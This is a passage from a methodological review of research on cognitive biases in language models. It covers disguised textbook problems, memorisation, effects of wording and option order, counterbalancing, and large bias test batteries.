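| Llama 2 70B | 2.8 (n.s.) | 13.6 | −1 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.0 | 45.6 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 21.6 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.8 | 15.8 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30.6 | 26.0 | 29 |
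| Mistral Large | 53.6 | 48.2 | 19 |

Sixteen of the 18 comparisons between Linda and Bob were significant, and some of the falls were very large. Jiang and colleagues attribute the falls to the name "Linda", but the Bob example differs in other ways too. Bob studied environmental science and has a fitting job at a renewable energy company, whereas Linda's problem illustrates the fallacy so well because her job as a bank teller does not suit her. The correct answer also comes first in Linda's problem and second in Bob's, and most of the templates for the test problems put it first. A model that copied the position of the correct answer in the example would therefore have done better after Linda's problem than after Bob's, even if the name had no effect.

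The celebrity experiment changed less of the wording. One problem supposes that Taylor Swift will tour in 2027 and asks whether it is more likely that her first show flops, or that it flops but she sells over a million tickets for the tour. When "Lauren" replaced Taylor Swift, most models chose the correct first option more often. Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected every null hypothesis in this experiment, but their own figures show that only 19 of the 54 tests were significant. Thirteen of those 19 came from the 18 tests in which the model saw no solved examples. The effect also has little to do with remembering a test question. A million tickets is plausible for Taylor Swift but surprising for an unknown Lauren, so the famous name makes the wrong answer more tempting, as Linda's politics do for people.

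Another comparison in the study gives better evidence about the human bias itself. In 400 generated problems, the longer option included an added detail that fitted the story, and the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant one. On 360 of the problems, GPT-4o, with no example to follow, was wrong with the fitting detail and right with the irrelevant one. On five, it did the opposite. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo were 357 and seven. Bini and colleagues had found that GPT-4 never made the human error on the original Linda problem, so testing only the textbook item would have missed a strong tendency toward the same fallacy.

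This comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the irrelevant details, and some may have been odd enough for a model to reject without applying any rule of probability. A phrase beginning with "because" may also lead a model to choose the better explanation instead of the more probable event. The error was easy to correct, at least in GPT-4o. After the model was shown three solved examples, its answers to the two versions differed on only one of the 400 problems.

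### Disguised problems on newer models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the comparison between Linda and Bob on later models. In the closest retest, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave classic probability paradoxes and disguised versions of them to eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested each model with and without written-out reasoning. The models answered the classic versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by more than 20 percent on average on the disguised versions. Most of the models that did worst were answering without written-out reasoning.

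This fall only roughly measures the role of memory. Some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the disguise, so memory may still have helped them. But a longer and stranger story may be harder to follow even for a reader who has never seen the original.

One disguised problem shows that memory can also cause mistakes. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant secretly wants one particular sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the other sheep. The host was certain to reveal that sheep if the contestant's door hides the wanted one, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if it hides the car. The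 contestant should therefore stay, which wins two times out of three. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the original problem.

The contrast between a textbook item and its disguise was even sharper for Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version about a different person 500 times. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time, with an average confidence of about 95 percent in its wrong answers.

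A single edited problem could be unusual, so the researchers followed up by collecting 15,000 answers to 30 conjunction problems. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54 percent of them, and its accuracy varied greatly with the formulation and the order of the answer options. Memory of the textbook item may explain the perfect score on the original, but it does not explain why some unfamiliar versions were so much harder than others. Disguising a problem did not always matter. Jev solved all six original puzzles of the cognitive reflection type, and all three adapted ones, every time.

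### Naming the experiment and inventing the content

These studies change the content of a problem, but they do not test whether a model behaves differently because it knows which experiment it is in. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied the content and the model's cues about the experiment separately in a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Half of the prompts named the experiment, for example by saying that the model was taking part in a study on anchoring bias. The other half presented the same task as routine work. Within each half, the task used either the textbook content or invented content with a matching structure, such as made-up commodities in place of general-knowledge questions.

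Bose tested each of these four conditions with three personas: no assigned personality, an agreeable one and a disagreeable one. A single sentence in the prompt described each assigned personality. Bose ran every combination with 20 random seeds and eight to twelve items. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two experiments that Bose left out of the main results.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no assigned personality. The framing score is the share of choices for the certain option when outcomes are described as gains, minus that share when they are described as losses. The sunk cost score is how much past spending changes the share of decisions to continue.

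| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

The clearest example of how naming an experiment can change a model's answers involves conformity, which is not one of the usual judgment biases. In Solomon Asch's original studies, people judged which of three lines matched another after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. Bose's version showed the model a transcript with the wrong answers of five scripted participants. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's answer. When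 the prompt named it, the model gave the group's answer 83.3 percent of the time, often after stating the correct one. The model was apparently matching its answer to what the experiment seemed to call for, since it had not misjudged the lines.

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models unless the prompt also gave them an agreeable personality. When the prompt did both, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2 percent of the textbook trials but only 3.8 percent of those with invented content, where strings of symbols replaced the lines. One would expect such a drop if the model was recalling Asch's experiment in particular. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent. The comparison between models is not quite fair, however, because the Llama models made errors on up to 10 percent of the symbol tasks even without a group to influence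 them, and gpt-oss-120B made almost none.

Anchoring followed the opposite pattern, depending on the content rather than the name. The index was exactly 0.000 on known facts, because the model recalled the answer regardless of the anchor. On invented quantities it was about 0.95, so the model's estimates nearly matched the anchor.

Returning the anchor may be sensible, even though it looks like an extreme bias. Suppose a prompt asks whether a tonne of an invented mineral costs more or less than 400 credits, and then asks for the price. Nothing else indicates whether the price is closer to 4 credits or 4 million, so 400 is a reasonable guess. Bose gives equal weight to this explanation and to bias. People usually know something about the quantity in an anchoring question, and their estimates move partway toward the anchor. The experiment didn't test gpt-oss-120B on quantities it would have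 known something about, so it doesn't show whether the model's estimates would do the same.

The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Without the name, the model almost always took the certain option, for both gains and losses. With the name, it took the certain option in 99.4 percent of the textbook trials about gains and 37.5 percent of those about losses. The effect was stronger on invented content, though it should have been weaker if the model had been repeating the published percentages. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied this more freely to a story with no remembered answer.

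This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Each framing condition used one fixed scenario, so the difference between 0.619 and 0.787 could come from details of either story. Imperatrice and colleagues found the opposite when they edited the framing problem for Jev. Jev chose the certain option almost every time, but the framing still changed the probability it gave the gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses raised that probability by about 34 percentage points on the original problem and lowered it by about 11 points on the edited one. Their study also had only one edited scenario, and Jev is a different kind of system. With so few stories, we can't tell from either study how framing effects change when the content is unfamiliar.

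The sunk cost effect was absent under every condition, with every score within 0.019 of zero. But Bose's stories state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, so past spending had little chance to affect the decision. Scores based only on choices can also miss small effects. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 of its sunk cost trials, but earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent on the original problem, and from zero to about 9 percent on the edited one.

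### What the assigned personalities changed

A single sentence about personality sometimes affected the models' responses more than the experimental manipulation did. The disagreeable personality removed conformity in all three models. In the named framing experiment it reversed the effect, so that gpt-oss-120B preferred to gamble when the outcomes were gains. The scores were −0.319 on the textbook story and −0.456 on the invented one. The disagreeable personality had little effect on anchoring. In an experiment on returning favours, the agreeable model complied with every request and the disagreeable one with almost none, whether or not the other person had done it a favour first.

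The wording of the personalities explains some of this. The agreeable character "values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". These descriptions are close to instructions to conform or not, so Bose treats the results as effects of these sentences, not as evidence about agreeableness as a trait.

Assigned personalities also affected whether the model took part. The fifth experiment asked it to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt used the textbook groups and named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 percent of the time without an assigned personality, but only about 2 percent of the time with either of the two it was given. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes. The model showed modest favouritism when it did answer,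 but the scores are hard to compare across conditions because refusal rates differed so much.

Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, so the contrasts between conformity, anchoring, framing and sunk costs were shown only in gpt-oss-120B. Bose also did not test prompts that gave the experiment the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, so it is unclear whether the model recognised the experiment or reacted to the word "conformity". The textbook trials suggest that recognition alone had little influence. They used some of the best-known material in psychology, yet the model showed almost no conformity or framing effect unless the prompt named the experiment.

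### Reasoning problems with new content

Some human-like effects persist on newly written questions without any such prompting. One is the tendency to reason better when the logical answer is also believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new problems with the same structures as published ones and gave them to five language models and nearly a thousand people. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, are several generations old.

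One task was to judge whether an argument is logically valid. People often accept the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Both versions are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors may not include any students. On new problems of this type, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion sounded true.

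The researchers also wrote new versions of Wason's card task. Some had realistic rules, for example that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport. Others had arbitrary rules, for example that a card with a plural word must also have a positive emotion. People and three of the five models did better with realistic rules, while the other two models showed only a marginally significant advantage. On the easiest task, comparing sizes, content did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models.

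The individual arguments that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models, even after the researchers accounted for believability and validity. On the card task, however, people most often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models made this mistake less often and were more likely to pick a card to which the rule does not apply.

Memory of particular questions cannot easily explain these results. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have picked up the effect from faulty reasoning in human-written text. Or they may have developed it for the same reason people do, which is that most of what they read is true, so an answer that fits the facts is usually right.

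Content effects of this kind complicate the tests of memory. A model may do worse on a disguised item because the new story makes the wrong answer more tempting, in which case people might do worse on it too. One remedy is to give the same new items to people, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Another is to remove the meaning from the items. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) used a variant of the Linda problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café, and asked whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. Four older models gave no correct answers in 80 attempts, though Gemini declined to choose in 19 of these.

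Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the key words with meaningless codes, so that the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". The models now answered correctly in 13 of 40 attempts when the prompt described in general terms what the codes stood for, and in 14 of 40 when it did not. This suggests that the meaning of the words caused some of the errors, but the improvement varied widely by model and prompt. GPT-4 was right in all ten attempts with the descriptions and in only one without them, while Gemini was right in none with them and all ten without them. Llama 2 was wrong in every attempt.

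### Close variants of known questions

A more basic objection to disguised items is that a question with only minor changes may still count as contaminated. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds. Changes can range from new names in a well-known test to a substantially different scenario, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues do not think anyone has a clear account of how much novelty is enough.

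The objection applies to most of the experiments on the conjunction fallacy. Many of the disguised problems still describe someone and then offer a short option and a longer one that adds a detail. A model that had learned from explanations of the Linda problem to pick the shorter option would pass them all without considering probability. One way to detect this is to change the problem so that the learned answer is wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement, and the second is correct because the description states it. The paper presents the answer from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium".

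The objection also weakens the argument that a bias that survives new content can't come from memory. Bose's invented framing problem still offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and many of the realistic rules in the new card tasks resemble published ones about drinking ages. Bose accepts that invented content rules out only word-for-word recall, since a model may have learned in general what such an experiment is supposed to show.

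But we cannot require test questions to be completely new to a model, because people also rely on what they have seen before. Grzankowski and colleagues note that prior exposure and the wording of a task strongly affect human performance on cognitive tests. They also warn against concluding too much from a failure on an altered question. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon cannot operate on the boy because he is her son. Models have continued to answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother even when the riddle says the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people overlooking the wrong name in the question about Moses and the Ark, a mistake that nobody takes to mean that people cannot reason.

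A more informative test would give models and people the same series of variants, each less like the textbook question than the last. If a model's bias changed abruptly after the first small alteration while people's stayed the same, memory would be the likely cause. None of these experiments varied the resemblance in measured steps, so they don't show how different from the original a question must be before memory stops affecting the answer.

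## Experiments that change only the wording or the answer format

Disguising a textbook question gives it a new story, which can make the problem harder or the wrong answer more tempting. Other experiments keep the story and facts fixed and change only the phrasing, the order of the options or their labels, none of which should affect the answer. If these changes shift a model's answers as much as an anchor does, an experiment that uses only one wording cannot show whether its result reflects a bias or the wording.

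Lin describes a 2024 study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models appeared to share common human preferences, such as saving more lives and saving people over animals. Oh and Demberg then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. Rewriting the instruction "Respond with one word only" as a polite question also changed the models' judgments. In other work that Lin reviews, trivial changes such as extra spaces or different punctuation shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is the largest shift reported, and it is for accuracy on ordinary tasks, so typical effects on a bias score may be much smaller.

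### Sampling error and wording error

A bias score from a single wording has two sources of error. Sampling error arises because the software draws each answer at random, and more runs reduce it. Wording error arises because the experimenter picked one phrasing out of many equivalent ones, and no number of runs with that phrasing will reduce it. If a study tests *J* wordings of a paired prompt and runs each one *R* times, the standard error of the average score is roughly

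*SE* = √(*w*²/*J* + *s*²/(*JR*))

Here *w* is the standard deviation of the true score across wordings, and *s* is the standard deviation of the score across runs. Suppose that *w* is 0.10, *s* is 0.30, and a researcher can do 1,000 runs.

| Design | Standard error from sampling alone | Standard error from both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 20 wordings, 50 runs each | 0.009 | 0.024 |

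A result can be highly significant across runs and still tell us little about the next wording. In an invented example, an average score of 0.08 is more than eight standard errors from zero if the researcher counts only sampling error. If the researcher also counts variation between wordings, the same score from a single wording is less than one standard error from zero, so another wording could easily have shown no bias or a reversed one. With 20 wordings, the score is more than three standard errors from zero, and the bias passes this stricter test.

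A similar gap appears in real data when a study uses questions, instead of wordings, as the unit of analysis. Kraishan added an instruction to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by 0.015 on average, which is about a tenth of the average anchoring score. The 95 percent interval over all the cells of the experiment excluded zero (−0.026 to −0.004), but when Kraishan counted each question as one observation, the effect just missed significance (*p* = .057). Even five shifts in the same direction are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce them one time in 16.

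Researchers also make many choices that they rarely vary. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates these choices with a test of anchoring that combines nine models and five estimation questions with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor and two rules for outliers.

That makes 2,430 versions of the experiment, with 54 for each combination of model and question. Two researchers could each run a different one of the 54, defend their choice, and reach opposite conclusions.

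How a study handles outliers can affect its results as much as the prompt does. In 3 to 4 percent of the trials with invented quantities, the model Bose tested for anchoring rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. A few such answers would dominate a mean, so Bose reports medians and gives the outlier rate separately.

### Yes-or-no questions about the same facts

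A yes-or-no question has to name one of the possible answers, and a model may favour that answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* with 756 short cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics, expanded into 54,756 questions. They call the result a framing effect, although the questions do not contrast gains with losses.

In one legal case, a customer wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. Each category appears in a plain question and a negated one, so the correct answers are yes twice and no twice. The table compares these with the answers that two simple habits would produce.

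| Question | Correct answer | Model that always agrees | Model that accepts any category named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both habits give two correct answers out of four, and the plain questions alone could not distinguish them. In the paper's example, the model shows both patterns. It agrees with all four questions when they stand alone, but it accepts both categories when each question also cites a reason from the story, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop.

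Kim and colleagues ran the test on nine open models from four families, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured strict accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. They found that a model could have strong average accuracy and still have strict accuracy near zero.

Strict accuracy is a severe standard because a model must answer every version of a case correctly. Cases with yes-or-no questions average about 63 versions. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only 4 percent of cases, and a model that was right 99 percent of the time would do so in 53 percent. A strict accuracy near zero therefore shows that a user can't count on the same answer to every phrasing, but it doesn't show that any one phrasing has a large effect. Comparing questions that name the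 correct answer with questions that name a wrong one gives better evidence of a systematic shift.

Some of the errors may also come from the questions. In English, answering "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either that the statement is wrong or that it is not a courts question. The categories can also overlap. A claim against a shop is arguably both a courts question and a consumer one, so a model that accepts both categories may be reading the case reasonably, though agreeing that it belongs to neither would still be an error.

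*Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* reports that open models from five families tended to reinforce assumptions in the user's question and changed their conclusions when the wording switched between positive and negative. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, adding biased wording to radiology exam questions lowered the accuracy of the models tested.

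### Positive and negative wordings

Reversing a question from positive to negative can change the direction of a measured bias as well as its size. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) showed this in *DeFrame* for social stereotypes, which are not judgment biases but raise the same measurement problem. One of their tests uses stories about two people that leave out the information needed to answer a question about them, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive when the model's answers other than "unknown" tend to match a stereotype, and negative when they tend to go against it.

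The table gives the scores for stories about disability.

| Model | Positive or neutral wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.3 | 17.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.1 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 29.5 |

All eight models had higher scores under negative wording. Two models' scores changed sign, so a researcher who used only positive questions would have concluded that these models lean against the stereotype. Across all the categories in this test, the bias was on average twice as large under negative wording.

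A change of sign may mean that the score partly measures something other than a stereotype. Suppose a model tends to name the disabled person whatever the question is. Its answers would go against the stereotype when it is asked who did well and match it when it is asked who did badly. If this explanation is right, half the difference between the two scores measures that tendency, and their average measures the stereotype. For Llama 3.2 3B these are 20.7 and 7.4, so the tendency to name one person was nearly three times as strong as the stereotype.

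The effect of negative wording also depended on the task. Negative wording raised measured bias on one task but lowered it on open-ended prompts. Lim and colleagues took 52 open-ended prompts that invite a stereotyped reply, wrote an opposite version of each and paraphrased all of them four times. All eight models gave harmful replies more often to the positive versions. Llama 3.2 3B did so for 8.8 percent of positive prompts and 3.5 percent of negative ones. Models may have learned to refuse openly negative requests more reliably than requests that present the same stereotype as a compliment.

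Lim and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias often lowered the average bias across wordings without closing the gap between positive and negative versions. Their own method has the model consider the opposite wording and then revise its first answer. This method reduced the gap by an average of 92 percent on the stories about two people.

### Option order and counterbalancing

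The order of options in a multiple-choice test is also arbitrary, and Sumita and colleagues list it among the known influences on models' answers. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues distinguish primacy bias, a preference for early items, from recency bias, a preference for late ones. They also examine preferences for common tokens and for the answer that appears most often among the examples in a prompt. None of these four preferences depends on what the options mean, but each can look like a judgment bias if the experimenter always puts the "biased" answer in the favoured place.

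A preference for whichever option is listed first can look like status quo bias. Suppose a prompt asks whether a firm should keep its current supplier or switch to an equally good one. Option A is to keep the supplier, and the model chooses it in 70 of 100 runs. When the experimenter swaps the options, so that A is to switch and B is to keep, the model chooses to keep the supplier in only 30 of 100 runs. It has chosen the first option 70 percent of the time in both orders and shown no preference for the current supplier.

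Showing each option equally often in each position is called counterbalancing. If the two influences simply add together, the results from the two orders separate them:

status quo preference = (share keeping when listed first + share keeping when listed second) / 2 − 0.5

position preference = (share keeping when listed first − share keeping when listed second) / 2

In the example, the status quo preference is (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 − 0.5 = 0, and the position preference is (0.70 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. If the shares were 0.80 and 0.40, the position preference would still be 0.20, but the status quo preference would be 0.10. Counterbalancing would then remove the effect of order and leave a real status quo bias.

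A paired-prompt test removes some position effects without counterbalancing. If the control and treatment prompts list the options in the same order, a constant preference for the first option raises both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The preference still affects the result if the two prompts list the options in different orders, or if the model relies more on position in one prompt, perhaps because that prompt is harder.

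Counterbalancing also has limits. A model that always picks the first option will keep the supplier in 100 percent of runs in one order and 0 percent in the other. The average is 50 percent, the same as for a model that ignores position and has no preference. But always picking the first option may hide a status quo bias that would appear in another format, so a study should report the results for each order as well as the average. Swapping the options also leaves the letter A in first place, so it can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. That requires varying the two independently, which takes four versions of a two-option question. A scale from 0% to 100% can only sensibly be reordered by reversing it.

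Large samples do not remove order effects. *First-Shown Answers Score Higher, so Small Gaps Are Noise*, an article by Fronset, a company that ranks language models, reports on 105,928 scores that models gave to other models' answers. Answers shown first averaged 7.82 out of 10, and those shown last averaged 7.55. The 0.27-point difference is small, but it exceeds the 0.2-point margin that Fronset requires before it ranks a model. The comparison assumes that better answers did not appear first more often. It also covers only scoring, so it does not measure how much order affects a choice between gambles.

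### The wording around an anchor

The words around an anchor may affect the answer on their own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested for this in models that score other work.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared the scores eight models gave with three prompts: an ordinary one, one with wording about a revision, and one that also included an earlier score as background data. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the third prompt lowered the ratings of every model except Llama 3.1 8B, with intervals that excluded zero.

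Which model appears most anchored depends on the unit used to measure the shift. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most in points, by 0.706. Relative to the spread of the scores, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1 had the largest falls, at 0.71 and 0.67 standard deviations, while Llama 3.3 70B moved by only 0.09.

The revision wording is a useful control because it shows how far ratings move without an earlier score in the prompt. The full prompt generally lowered ratings further, but it added a whole template along with the earlier score, so the extra drop reflects both. Isolating the score's effect would require keeping the template and changing only the score. An earlier score may also be real evidence of quality, so following it is a mistake only if the judge is supposed to form an independent opinion.

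Apparent relevance matters in estimation questions too. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that irrelevant anchors influenced models' estimates less than relevant ones, though most of the models it tested anchored at least as strongly as people do. Tests will therefore tend to measure more "bias" when they present the anchor as a plausible hint than when they present it as random.

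Researchers also choose whether to use high anchors, low anchors or both. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that high anchors pulled estimates more than low ones, and that less confident models moved further. A study that used only high anchors would therefore report more anchoring than one that used both. To compare the two directions fairly, a researcher has to decide when a high and a low anchor are equally far from the truth.

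*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* measures this distance in ratios. It sets the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5, then calculates

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. The high anchor is 300 away from the true value and the low anchor is 200 away, but both differ from it by a factor of 1.5. Estimates of 660 and 540 would give an index of about 0.25. The same proportional shift would give the same index for a question about thousands or millions, so large quantities do not dominate the average.

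The same study tests hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. It measures how much a model's probabilities shift when the prompt reveals the outcome, and how much they shift when the prompt also tells the model to ignore the outcome. The difference between the two shifts is the effect of the instruction. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake the instruction's effect for a lack of bias in the model.

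*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that more detailed prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9 percent. But wording affects some results more than others. In Bose's experiments, naming the study was enough to create a framing effect but barely changed anchoring, which depended on whether the model already knew the quantity.

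## Large test batteries built from many scenarios

A bias score from one story and one wording may reflect the story more than the model. Test batteries try to average out this effect by testing each bias in dozens or hundreds of generated scenarios. Malberg and colleagues, whose battery covers the most biases, found that most of these human biases also appear in models. But when Kraishan gave 30 of the same questions to newer models, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. The results may differ because the models are newer, but the content of the questions and the scoring formulas may matter more.

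### One template, a thousand tests

From a list of 188 cognitive biases, Malberg and colleagues chose the 30 that management publications mention most, skipping a few that they could not test on a model or that duplicated others. For each bias they wrote one pair of templates with gaps for the details. GPT-4o produced 200 scenarios, eight for each of 25 industry groups. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company decides whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials.

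GPT-4o also filled the gaps to suit each scenario, while a program supplied numbers such as anchors. A gap that appeared in both templates received the same text in each, so that the two prompts differed only where the design required it. With five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, this made 30,000 tests, or 1,000 per bias. Twenty models released in 2024 answered them at a temperature of zero. Each model could reason freely about the options, and a second call then extracted its choice. The simplest form of the score is

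*m* = *k* × (control answer − treatment answer) / (larger of the two answers)

where *k* is +1 or −1, whichever makes a human-like shift positive.

The average score was above zero for 24 of the 30 biases, though often only slightly. All 20 models showed the framing effect, which averaged 0.41, and anchoring averaged 0.39. Loss aversion averaged 0.33 but ranged from about zero in Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 in one of Microsoft's WizardLM models.

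Two biases were strongly reversed on average. Status quo bias scored −0.42. The two prompts in that test swap which option is already in place, and most models tended to choose the new option both times. The disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen, scored −0.69. Every model leaned toward selling the asset that had fallen. Investment guides often warn against the disposition effect, so the models may have been following that advice.

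Information bias, the tendency to seek information that cannot affect a decision, had the highest average, 0.54. In the original human experiments, people ordered medical tests whose results could not change the treatment. The template leaves out the condition that the information cannot change the decision. Its control question is how confident the model is about going ahead with a plan, and its treatment question is whether the model needs more information. These are different questions, since a sensible manager could be confident in a plan and still want to know more.

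Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. This is good evidence that GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates correctly, but a weakness in one bias's template would appear in all 1,000 tests of that bias, and this check would not catch it.

They also scored a program that chose options at random. Its signed scores averaged zero, as expected, but its absolute scores averaged 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the models, because its answers were erratic. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had one of the lowest average signed scores, but it also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Across the 20 models, neither size nor general capability was clearly related to bias.

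### Counting biased answers without a control

Size mattered more in *The Bias is in the Details*, which measured bias differently. Its researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. A program filled each template in 25 ways from lists of words and numbers, without using a language model. The researchers presented every version at five levels of detail and collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models.

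In these tests, software classed each free-text answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The share of biased answers averaged 17.8 percent for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 57.3 percent for the worst, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Because the tests have no control prompt, these figures cannot be used to tell how often a model would have given the same answer anyway, or to detect a reversal. In one example, the model must say whether it is good, bad or neither when people start laughing as you enter a room. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that picked at random would give a biased answer two-thirds of the time.

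Some questions also test other abilities. The study's example of framing is a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon is better because 89 percent of their patients survive. A model can therefore avoid the "bias" by subtracting 11 from 100. In an example of representativeness, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a type, the model must decide which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. Picking the person in the shirt as the therapist counts as biased, although clothing is some evidence of a person's job.

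The Qwen 2.5 models come in seven sizes, and their results changed with size. The table gives the percentage of biased answers, with o4-mini for comparison.

| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.7 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.1 | 86.8 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.8 | 65.2 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.0 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 38.9 |
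| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.7 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27.7 | 39.8 | 59.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.9 | 44.2 | 59.5 | 30.6 |
| o4-mini | 27.9 | 5.9 | 28.1 | 17.8 |

The average stops falling at 32 billion parameters, and the study found the same levelling off across its other models. Representativeness did not improve with size in this family. The study reports that models above 32 billion parameters reduce bias by up to 39.5 percent, but its abstract describes this figure as a reduction "in 39.5% of cases".

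More detailed prompts reduced most biases. The share of biased answers fell from 39.0 percent at the lowest level of detail to 34.5 percent at the highest, and for availability bias it fell from 27.8 to 12.9 percent at the fourth level. But prompts at the third and fourth levels also included a request to be objective, accurate or fair, so some of the improvement may come from that request.

Adding detail to the stories increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook their circumstances. For example, an interviewer might decide that an irritable candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. The share of biased answers rose from 33.3 percent at the first level of detail to 47.7 percent at the third. This increase of 14.4 percentage points is larger than the 8.8 percent given in the abstract. The researchers suggest that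 the extra details drew attention to the misleading parts of the story.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also score answers without checking whether a model's errors go in the same direction as people's. They define bias as a systematic departure from a correct answer that a program can compute, so a model could do badly without making any error that people make.

### The same questions with the opposite result

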